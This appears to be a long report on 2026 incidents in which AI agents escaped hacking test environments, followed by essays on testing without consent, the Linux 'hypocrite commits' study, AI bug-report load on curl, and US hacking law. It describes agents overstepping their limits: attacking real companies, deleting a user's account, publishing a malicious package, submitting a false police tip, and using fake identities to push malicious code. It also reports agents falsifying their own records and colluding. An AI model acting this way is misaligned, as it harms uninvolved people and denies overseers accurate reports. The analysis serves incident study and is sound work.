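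Many of the agents noted that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so these findings rest partly on the work of AI agents that the investigators call unreliable. But the investigators saw the unedited reasoning of the agents under test, and OpenAI's account agrees with theirs on the main points: the agents were trying to cheat, they worked together, and some recognised that they were exceeding their task.

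### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by July 24. It found a fourth in August. All four took place in practice environments built by Irregular, a company that supplies hacking tests.

In every case, Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the practice machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic also gave the models none of the rules of engagement that a hired tester would normally get, and did not tell them which systems they could attack.

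- **Claude Opus 4.6, an early version (January).** The model accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command did not work, and seven further attempts to give up also failed. It then broke into an outside party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.
- **Claude Opus 4.7.** The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. In four separate runs, the model failed to get the flag from the practice system, found the real company online and attacked it. The runs reached credentials and several hundred rows of customer data, and in at least one of them the model deleted a user's account.
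- **Claude Mythos 5.** The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 machines had installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of them leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter that company's live database.
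- **An internal research model.** The practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model looked for it on the internet, mistook neighbouring systems for other contestants' targets, and broke into one of them. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

Each of the four agents worked alone and pursued the flag it had been assigned. In its September reassessment, Anthropic reports no attempt by any of them to hide what it had done, whereas some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records.

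### How each model treated signs that the target was real

These models write out their reasoning before they act, so Anthropic could see how each one had interpreted the evidence. It also restarted the runs from chosen points, changed the text given to the model and recorded what the model did next. The September assessment applies these tests in depth to the three incidents found in July.

Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided that the site was probably fake. Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to copies of Mythos 5 that had not taken part in the attack. These copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, while the model had clearly described only about 1% as real during the attack.

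Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. When signs of a real system were added just before it committed to the plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The share in which it acted outside the practice environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

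The research model investigated the question more thoroughly, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, but it wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It also interpreted the evidence with a bias, though a smaller one than Mythos 5's. It treated 31% of the evidence from this period as a sign of a real system, while a fresh copy of the model treated 66% that way. The research model later stopped on its own, but that may have been luck. Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

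In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 described the website as real and the people in the database as real users. But it assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the site from the practice network and the names matched. When Anthropic interrupted the run to ask whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that it had none.

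The early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely, never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the outside machines as part of the exercise. Only 1% of its reasoning steps mentioned that the machines might belong to someone else, and none mentioned whether it had permission.

### Clues about permission

Since Opus 4.7 already took its target to be real, more evidence of that was unlikely to change its behaviour. Anthropic therefore compared a clue about the company's reality with two clues about permission:

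| Clue added to the replay | Any action against the real site | Changes, scans or attempts to get past access controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record of an established business | 67% | 17% |
| Notice from the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made almost no difference, but the notice cut attacks by about two thirds, and most of the remaining actions only read data. The percentages are all multiples of 1/48, so each condition was probably replayed 48 times or a small multiple of that, which is enough to show an effect as large as the notice's.

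The result suggests that Opus 4.7 would respect a refusal but did not check whether it had permission. In replays of key moments without added clues, it questioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time. This is risky in a system that can reach strangers' computers, because most websites do not carry a notice telling AI agents to keep out.

Reminders of scope also lost their effect quickly with Mythos 5. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder that only the named systems were in scope came immediately before its next step, but in 40% when the same reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that models tend to continue a course of action once they have started it, and the company saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. If so, a scope statement at the start of a run as long as these, which lasted 10 to 34 hours, may have limited effect by the end.

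### Why Anthropic revised its account

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents more on how the tests were set up and run than on misalignment in the models. It argued that the models had been misinformed. They had been instructed to capture a flag and told that they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

In September, Anthropic withdrew most of that excuse. Its July account had relied on what the models wrote about their surroundings, and the company now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about their beliefs from that evidence alone. The comparisons with fresh copies showed that Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of a real system when the evidence was separated from the attack. The model's stated confidence also varied with how Anthropic asked. 27% of its answers acknowledged possible harm when it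 was told they would stay private, compared with 13% otherwise.

Anthropic now identifies two faults in the models. They showed biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep going when the task could cause harm. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for signs of doubt that they had not written down, but calls those results only weakly suggestive.

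The reassessment also weakens the July account's tentative evidence that more advanced models behave better. Anthropic had observed that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but in replays this model usually did not stop at that point. Anthropic is most worried about Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, do better in most tests, so newer models may still be improving, though not steadily.

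Anthropic made this assessment of its own models, but it is more credible because it is less flattering than the company's first account. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

### One run in 23,500

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of these runs broke into a real organisation: four with Opus 4.7 and one each with Mythos 5 and the research model. The rate is therefore

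6 / 141,006 ≈ 1 / 23,500.

An event this rare is easy to miss. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have only about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in. But laboratories run these tests in enormous numbers. If each run independently carried this risk, the chance of at least one break-in over *n* runs would be

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)ⁿ,

which is about 63% for 23,500 runs and about 99% for 100,000. Another 141,006 runs under the same conditions would be expected to produce six more. One run can also harm many parties, as when 15 machines installed the package from Mythos 5.

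The four Opus 4.7 runs were not really independent, because they all used the same exercise and found the same company. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Either figure is an average over many tests, most of which probably had a working target that gave the agent no reason to look elsewhere. The risk can be far higher in a badly designed test. At OpenAI, about 700 of tens of thousands of agents joined the attack, or up to a few per cent.

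The fourth incident should be left out of this calculation because it was in a separate set of transcripts that the July search had missed. Adding it to the six without adding those transcripts to the 141,006 would give a wrong rate. Anthropic came across them while preparing material for METR. The first search was therefore incomplete, as SecurityWeek also reported. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside hacking tests, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

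There were also near misses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had exploited various faults in the set-up of the company's own test environments, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

### Cases at other organisations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other nine runs were therefore with Mythos 5, so about 21% of its 43 runs included such an action, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review.

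In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It used several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. When others challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert. Errors in the task sometimes led agents to conclude that they could not succeed within the rules. These errors do not fully explain the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where agents had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

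OpenAI disclosed another case at about the same time. According to the software company Hexnode, a misconfigured test let an OpenAI model exploit a real website that shared a name with a fictional target. Opus 4.7 had made the same mistake, so it seems unwise to give practice targets names that real organisations use. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

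The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October began with a much milder instruction. The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on July 18 the model came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the witness form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

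Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out filling in forms. Anthropic's disclosure also covered Claude models that exploited flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach paid data. The false tip required no hacking, which shows that an agent with ordinary web access can trouble people who have not agreed to a test by using a website in the normal way.

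### Operational failure or misaligned model?

Several commentators stress flaws in how the tests were set up more than the models' behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the cause was a faulty test environment, not a model's decision to break out. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, regards both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents as containment failures that well-established security practice could have prevented.

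Good evidence supports this view. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Small changes to the set-up also had large effects. An operator's note stopped Opus 4.7 entirely. When Anthropic offered the research model a way to end the task without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target dead. After its own incident, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and harness of its commercial products.

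Different models also behaved very differently in the same conditions, which the set-up does not explain. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates probably overstate real behaviour, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, and models that dismissed the exercise as fake were right. The differences between models are more informative, because all of them faced the same auditor.

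Bad set-up explains OpenAI's case least well. Its agents had no open route to the internet and made one, and some continued after writing that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI itself calls the behaviour misaligned and has found a plausible source in training. One of the training runs behind the main model sometimes rewarded agents for reaching things they were not supposed to, and they did this more often as the run went on. OpenAI's staff also failed to act on warnings, which let the attack go on longer but does not explain why agents began it.

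Operational failure better explains how the models in Anthropic's incidents reached outsiders, but misalignment better explains what they did next. Opus 4.7 is the clearest example. Nobody had given it a scope, but it deleted an account after seeing that the company and its users were real. A human tester in that position would be expected to stop and ask, even if the client had written the contract badly.

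The agents in the Anthropic and OpenAI tests were "misaligned" in a narrow sense. They were trying to pass, and the investigations did not find them pursuing a larger aim of their own. That distinction matters little to a company whose data they took, but it suggests that clear limits and solvable tasks would prevent many such cases. The reforms that followed, covered in a later section, mostly concern isolation, monitoring and training.

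### Who noticed, and how long notice took

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and an open-source maintainer recognised the bad code from AISI's test. Most other victims noticed nothing. The two companies that Anthropic could reach in July had not detected the break-ins. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police did not know of the false tip until Anthropic found it in its logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, a delay the police called unacceptable.

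Delays were long mainly because nobody was looking for incidents. Anthropic started its search in July, found three incidents in one day, and began notifying the organisations three days later. The earliest incident dated from April.

| Case | Main cause | Who noticed | Delay before notice | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Agents broke out of isolation; staff did not stop the tests after warnings | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days | Code run on 41 servers; private code, data and credentials taken |
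| Opus 4.7 | Open internet, no stated scope; model assumed it had permission | Anthropic | Up to 3 or 4 months | Customer data taken; a user account deleted |
| Mythos 5 | Open internet, no stated scope; model explained away evidence | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic traced it to the test | Up to 3 or 4 months | Package installed on 15 machines; one company's database entered |
| Research model | Open internet, no stated scope; target shut down | Anthropic | Up to 3 or 4 months | One company's systems entered and files downloaded |
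| Opus 4.6, early version | Open internet, no stated scope; command to quit failed | Anthropic | More than 6 months | Administrator access gained; one person's data read |
| AISI's exercise | Internet left on deliberately; some tasks misconfigured; agents used deception | AISI and a project maintainer | Days | None found; maintainer and others deceived or pestered |
| Philadelphia police form | Live websites used for tests; forms not ruled out | Anthropic | At least 72 days | False statement in police records |

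## What do testers owe to people who have not agreed?

Cathedral and CodeWall could each cite a published policy as a kind of invitation. Many organisations have published no such policy. Whether someone may test their systems anyway is an ethical question as well as a legal one, because a test's legality does not determine whether it helps or harms people.

Suppose a district hospital's website lets patients book appointments and read their test results. A security researcher with no connection to the hospital suspects that one patient could read another's results, and is considering running an agent against the live site without asking the hospital.

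### The case for testing anyway

A friendly test of the hospital's site adds to the hostile probes the site probably receives already. The added risk seems small, and the test might give the hospital a warning, but it helps only if the researcher finds a flaw before an attacker uses it and the hospital then repairs it in time. If the researcher can get a copy of the booking software, they can look for the flaw there, and the fact that attackers probe sites without permission is no reason to skip that step.

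Owners may also refuse a test to avoid embarrassment. The hospital's director might prefer not to know about a flaw that would be expensive to fix and unpleasant to announce, and the patients would never hear of the refusal. This is a better argument for testing without permission, because the person who decides has different interests from the people who would suffer. However, only a researcher who has asked for permission can make it. The director may also have a good reason that an outsider doesn't know about, such as a move to a new server next week. A researcher who still suspects a cover-up can go to the health regulator or the national cybersecurity agency, which can press the hospital without breaking into anything.

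Finally, the public relies on the site. Some patients have no other hospital to go to, so they have a strong interest in somebody testing it, but that doesn't mean they have chosen this researcher to do it. They also need the site to keep working, and some would object to a stranger's software reading their medical results, whatever the researcher's motive.

Together these arguments amount to a claim about expected harm. The test is worth its risk if

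*p* × *a* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that it finds a serious flaw, *a* the chance that reporting the flaw prevents an attack that would otherwise have happened, *L* the harm from that attack and *C* the expected harm from the test itself. A researcher who has examined many similar sites can make a fair guess at *p*. But *C* depends on whether the hospital has a working backup, who is on duty and which other systems share the server, and usually only the hospital knows that. Even someone who cares about nothing except outcomes therefore has a reason to ask first.

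### What the hospital and its patients would bear

If the agent crashes the booking page and the wards use the same database, nurses could lose their appointment lists as well. The researcher can make an outage less likely by working slowly, but cannot judge from outside how bad one would be.

The agent has to retrieve some test results to prove that one patient can read another's. A careful researcher would use two accounts of their own, which exposes nobody. Hospital accounts usually require a patient number, though, so an outsider may be unable to open any and have only strangers' records to test with. A patient whose blood test appears in the agent's transcript has lost some privacy even if the researcher deletes the transcript, and the model provider's logs may still hold a copy.

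The hospital's staff will see an intrusion and have no quick way to tell a researcher from a criminal. They may take the site offline themselves or spend the night on the phone with the police. In July, Hugging Face's staff contacted the FBI about agents that turned out to come from a test at OpenAI. Labeling the traffic "security research" helps only a little, because a criminal could add the same label.

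Even if nothing goes wrong, one can still object that the researcher decides how much risk the patients will run, and takes the credit if the test succeeds. The hospital's consent is an imperfect substitute for the patients' own, since they had no vote on its security budget either. But unlike an anonymous tester, the hospital has to answer to them through complaints and regulators.

The case against testing without permission seems stronger than the case for it when the test goes beyond what an ordinary visitor could see. The researcher can still note the software version that the site shows to everyone, and warn the hospital if that version has a known flaw. This provides part of the benefit of testing at almost no risk.

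### Consent in research ethics

Academic researchers have faced similar conflicts for decades. The Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles for medical and behavioural research in the United States: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded, applies these principles to research on computers and networks and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

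The main change is in which people a researcher must consider. US research rules protect "human subjects", meaning living people whom a researcher interacts with or obtains identifiable private information about. Dittrich and Kenneally ask instead whether the research could harm people, even if its subject is a machine. The hospital researcher is studying a website, so on a narrow reading the study has no human subjects. On the broader view, the researcher has to consider the patients, the hospital, the hosting company and even the criminals who might read the published results.

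Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. People must receive a description of the project and its risks, understand it, and be free to refuse or withdraw. Consent to one use doesn't extend to another, and one member's consent doesn't bind the rest of a group. An ethics board can waive the requirement if the research meets four conditions:

- It carries no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
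- Nobody could practicably do the research without the waiver.
- The subjects receive further information afterwards, where appropriate.

Dittrich and Kenneally give the example of a botnet, a network of hijacked home computers. Researchers could not contact the hundreds of thousands of people who owned those computers. The hospital is a single organisation that testers can phone, so a test of its website fails the third condition. The test probably also fails the first, because the agent may open medical records.

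Beneficence means weighing the risks to individuals against the benefit to society. The researcher's own benefit doesn't count, so a startup cannot include the publicity from a successful break-in. In judging the risks, boards should consider those people already face in normal computer use, including crashes and infections. This comparison gives some support to the point that attackers ask no permission. But Dittrich and Kenneally apply it to accidental side effects, such as malicious software escaping from a laboratory that is studying it, whereas breaking into patients' records is deliberate.

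It is unjust to choose people to study merely because it is convenient. An agent told to find an impressive demonstration would probably make the same mistake by choosing whichever hospital was easiest to break into.

These principles are not binding by themselves. EPIC (2012), a US privacy organisation, objected that they were unenforceable and gave individuals few rights, and urged the Department to follow federal privacy law instead. Dittrich and Kenneally recommend no enforcement mechanism. They address companies and independent researchers as well as universities, but a security startup seldom has an ethics board that could reject a project.

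### From scanners to agents

Some research reaches millions of systems without consent, and most security researchers accept it. An internet-wide scan sends the same simple request to every public address, for example to count the servers that still run an outdated program. By custom, researchers who run such scans identify themselves, usually through a web page at the scanning address that explains the purpose. They also limit the load on any one network, and they keep a list of networks whose owners have objected so that they can skip them in future. Scans run this way fit the conditions for a waiver of consent well, because nobody could ask every owner and the burden on each one is tiny.

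All of this depends on knowing beforehand what the scanner will send. With an agent that chooses its own next step, nobody knows that.

Testers can still identify themselves, though less fully. The harness can send all traffic through one labelled address, but the web page at that address can describe only the limits of the test, because the operator doesn't know in advance what steps the agent will take. Traffic also goes unlabelled if the agent finds another route, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face through accounts on other services.

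A cap on the number of requests is still easy to enforce, but it protects people less than it used to because an agent's requests vary more than a scanner's. A single action by an agent can do more harm than many identical probes. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real user's account during one of Anthropic's tests.

Opt-out rules are fair when people who stay silent risk almost nothing, but they work least well for agents. If an agent may break into any system whose owner hasn't objected, the owners who have never heard of the test bear the whole risk. In Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 behaved much as if it were following an opt-out rule, usually respecting a refusal but hardly ever considering whether it had permission. An agent must therefore have the owner's permission before it starts. Since nobody can list the agent's actions in advance, the owner has to agree to boundaries: which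 systems the agent may touch, what it may change, which data it may open and who can stop it.

A harness can record every action an agent takes, which makes it easier to tell people afterwards. Dittrich and Kenneally advise researchers to prepare a list of people to contact before anything goes wrong. A list alone would not have spared the Philadelphia police from waiting 72 days to hear about a false tip, because nobody at Anthropic had yet found the tip in the logs.

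### The "hypocrite commits" study

In the exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent used fake identities to pressure an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had done something similar on purpose six years earlier.

Anyone can propose a patch to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Maintainers review each patch before accepting it. The researchers wanted to know whether a contributor could get a vulnerability past the maintainers by hiding it in an apparently useful fix. They began sending these "hypocrite commits", as they called them, in August 2020. According to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, they submitted five patches in all from two invented accounts.

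The researchers defended the deception by arguing that a warning would have alerted reviewers and spoiled the test. They planned to reveal each flaw as soon as a reviewer approved the patch, so that it would not reach users. The university's ethics board had ruled that the study was not research on humans. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later reviewed the university's submissions and found that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main kernel.

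The ethics board's ruling is hard to defend because the study tested code review, in which people read patches. Dittrich and Kenneally had warned eight years earlier that boards with little technical expertise might wrongly exempt computer research.

The need for surprise made it difficult to ask for consent, but there were ways around this. Companies often test their own staff with fake phishing e-mails that only a manager knows about. Linux has no manager who could consent for everyone, since its reviewers include volunteers and employees of many firms. The researchers could instead have asked maintainers to agree to receive test patches at an unspecified time in the following year. Some reviewers might have read more carefully for a while, which would have made the result less exact.

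The dispute peaked in April 2021, when people at the university sent more faulty patches. A student explained that the patches came from a new static analyser. Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected to receiving clearly incorrect patches without any warning. He banned contributions from the university. The Advisory Board soon concluded that the senders had apparently acted in good faith. They suffered for the earlier deception, which had made an ordinary batch of bad patches look like another experiment.

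HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports that the university had also submitted nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018. Maintainers now had to question all of them, although the study involved only five patches.

The Linux Foundation asked for a full account of the study and the withdrawal of the resulting paper. The researchers apologised and withdrew it. Kroah-Hartman replied, in a message quoted by It's FOSS, that the group and the university would have to take the steps in the Foundation's letter before they could regain the community's trust. In May the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering* (2021) apologised again, for the "extra work caused by our inappropriately designed" project, and the maintainer Kees Cook (2021) thanked the researchers for the apology. *The TAB report on the UMN affair* says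 that the Advisory Board recommended internal review of patches and a guide to good practice for researchers. The study did no known damage to the kernel, but it took up a great deal of maintainers' time and made them less willing to trust contributors.

### Reports that nobody asked for

Searching open-source code needs no permission, and an honest bug report deceives nobody, but it uses up the same kind of time.

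curl, the data-transfer tool, runs in an estimated thirty billion installations and has a security team of about seven people. By early July 2025 only about 5% of that year's reports had described real vulnerabilities. CoClaw, a website that retells posts by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reports that each one typically occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. If *h* is the hours per report and *s* the share that are real, the cost of checking for each real flaw is

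*h* / *s* = 30 to 240 hours

at a share of 5%. wolfSSL's *Why is wolfSSL reporting so many CVEs?* (2026), a post by a company that makes encryption software, calls the threat from AI in this period "a denial of service attack on human attention span".

curl stopped paying bounties in January 2026, and the reports then improved. By April the confirmed share had recovered to about 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which would bring the cost per real flaw down to roughly 10 to 80 hours. But Stenberg's weekly note of 11 April 2026 puts the rate of reports at a little over double that of 2025. If each report takes as long to check as before, the total work doubles too, and the maintainers then have more real flaws to repair. By November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the 87 that the bounty had brought in since April 2019.

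Accurate reports are in one way more demanding than false ones, which a maintainer can close and forget. Stenberg, in *"ignore the slop"* (2026), writes that ignoring a proven vulnerability because an AI found it would be a disservice to curl's users, or even a betrayal. A stranger with an accurate report can therefore oblige maintainers to spend days on it instead of on the work they had planned.

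They accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes immediate relief and time for neglected features. One person sent a report to his private address anyway, and he ignored it. The pause was a kind of opt-out, and like the hospital director's refusal, it affected users who had no say. Stenberg doubts that attackers gained much from it but says he doesn't yet know.

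Lbath and colleagues give a confirmed share of 97% for wolfSSL, far above curl's 5%. The two figures are hard to compare. The 97% comes from an October 2026 post about wolfSSL's part in an Anthropic security initiative, so the company may have requested those reports. The two projects may also mean different things by "confirmed".

curl's own experience with Anthropic shows how much the definition matters. In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. On 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one e-mail. According to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities and 36 to be "just bugs". Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. VulnCheck's less favourable-looking tally of 34 curl reports was probably a partial count of the same batch. So 11% of the reports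 were correct about a vulnerability, but 41 of the 45, or 91%, had found something that needed fixing. By that second measure curl is not far from wolfSSL.

### Proof, patch or restraint

A finder who reports a flaw in code that anyone can copy should normally send a proof. Stenberg writes that producing one used to be complicated for reporters and now takes "a prompt or two", whereas checking a claim without one can take several maintainers hours. It is fair to ask this of the finder, who chose to start the work and can produce the proof with less effort. wolfSSL's disclosure policy (2026) requires a working proof or concrete steps to reproduce the flaw, and the company closes bulk findings without review if they show no sign of manual analysis. Lbath and colleagues found two bounty programmes with a similar requirement, but no measurement of its effect.

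On a live system, by contrast, testers have a duty to limit what they do to prove a flaw. The hospital researcher should accept a weaker report rather than open more records to make the proof more convincing.

A proof also doesn't show that a flaw matters. The OSS Scanner reports came with working tests, but most described problems that users were unlikely to meet. Stenberg complains that models construct strange combinations of options and treat every small discrepancy as a vulnerability. The finder therefore owes a realistic account of who could be harmed. It should preferably be short, since Stenberg also finds AI-written reports far too long.

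Lbath and colleagues advise finders who use language models to include a proposed fix with their reports. This seems right for companies that search at scale and gain customers or publicity from the results. An amateur who has found one serious flaw but cannot write a good patch should still report it. Bad patches waste maintainers' time. Some of the patches curl received were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work out the fix, and the change suggested in the completely wrong report would have created the vulnerability that the report described.

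Restraint is harder to judge, because a finder who says nothing leaves the flaw in place for someone else to discover. Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people cannot review candidate flaws as fast as its models find them. Sending the unreviewed candidates would overwhelm maintainers, but holding them back would leave any real flaws unfixed. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* lets maintainers opt in to findings that no person has reviewed, if their projects can already keep up with serious reports.

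Maintainers' consent to a large batch of reports, however, is a poor test of whether a given report is worth sending. An Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported curl's worst flaw in years before curl had enrolled. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. In the batch that curl did request, the maintainers rated nothing above low severity. Someone who has proven a severe flaw should report it whether or not anyone has asked. Reports of trivial flaws can wait for an invitation, and maintainers can withdraw that invitation. Stenberg says it is reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this minor.

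## Who is legally responsible when the target has not agreed?

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, whether a person types the commands or has a program run them. These laws suit cases where a person sends an agent to attack a chosen target, but they are much harder to apply when an agent gets out of a laboratory's test environment and enters someone else's server, because no person decided to access that server.

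### Aimed agents and stray agents

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from a US law firm, sets out three cases. If a user tells an agent to hack a system, the agent is an instrument and the criminal intent is the user's. If a user gives an agent a vague goal, such as finding out what a competitor charges, and it breaks into a system to reach that goal, liability depends largely on how foreseeable the break-in was. The hardest case to prosecute is one in which an agent goes beyond an authorised test into systems that neither its developer nor its operator expected it to enter.

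Cathedral and CodeWall both directed their agents at targets, although CodeWall let a model choose McKinsey. The agents that attacked Hugging Face from an OpenAI test went beyond the test's intended limits.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, section 1030 of the federal criminal code. Its most general offence, section 1030(a)(2), covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and so obtains information. Section 1030(a)(5) covers damage, meaning harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. The Act defines loss separately, and it includes a victim's reasonable costs of investigating and repairing an intrusion. Loss matters mainly in civil claims, which normally require at least $5,000 of it within a year.

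| Element | A person aims an agent at the system | An agent strays there from a test |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The person enters the system with the agent as a tool | A court has to decide whose access it was |
| No authorisation | Depends on any contract or published policy | Nearly always met, as the owner has not heard of the test |
| Intent | Usually clear from the instructions | Usually missing, as nobody chose the system |
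| Information, damage or loss | Met if the agent copies data or disrupts the system | Often met; Hugging Face lost private code and credentials |

The leading case on authorisation is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which Wu describes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*. A police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to search. His department forbade searches for that purpose, but the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to access that part of the system and his motive made no difference. The Court feared that the opposite reading of the law would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

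For bug bounties, *Van Buren* suggests a difference between breaking a rule inside a system the owner has opened to testers and breaking into one the owner has left closed. A researcher who publicises a flaw too early has probably breached the programme's terms but not the CFAA, whereas one whose agent gets past the login of an excluded database has broken into a closed system. Many cases will fall in between, such as XBOW's use of automation on a programme that banned scanners, and the Court did not decide whether a written policy alone can make a system closed.

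Some unwelcome acts do not bypass any access restriction. Anyone can open the Philadelphia police's witness form, so Claude's false tip was probably not unauthorised access. Laws against false reports may not cover it either, because they generally require a person who knows that the report is false.

### Can recklessness fill the gap in intent?

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that the July 2026 incidents could expose a laboratory to criminal liability. They rely on section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. A laboratory may be recklessly disregarding a known risk if it runs a very capable hacking agent with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world.

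This argument addresses only half of the offence. A prosecutor has to prove

intentional unauthorised access **and** reckless damage,

and the laboratory's carelessness is evidence for the second part alone. A company can be extremely reckless about what its agents might damage without having meant them to enter anyone's system. The neighbouring provisions don't help much. Section 1030(a)(5)(C) requires no particular state of mind about the damage but keeps the requirement of intentional access. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) requires a person to cause damage intentionally, which is harder to show here. The Senate report on the 1986 Act explained "intentional" as meaning that the act or result was the person's "conscious objective", and a break-in that the laboratory tried to prevent hardly fits that description.

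Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the internet in November 1988. He wanted it to spread unnoticed and tried to limit the number of copies on each machine, but it copied itself faster than he expected and crashed computers across the country. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that under the law's wording at the time, only the access had to be intentional.

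Morris's program resembles an agent in that it spread without further direction from him. Someone who releases a program to enter other people's computers cannot escape liability by saying they did not choose each one. The decision would therefore support a case against a person who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find. But Morris designed his program to enter strangers' machines, whereas OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside the test. *Morris* does not establish that access can be intentional when the person responsible was trying to prevent it.

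*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), another case that Cohen and colleagues cite, has the same limitation. The court allowed the claim that Porsche had the necessary intent when a remote software update damaged a customer's car. Porsche had meant to send the update to the car, even if it had not meant to damage it.

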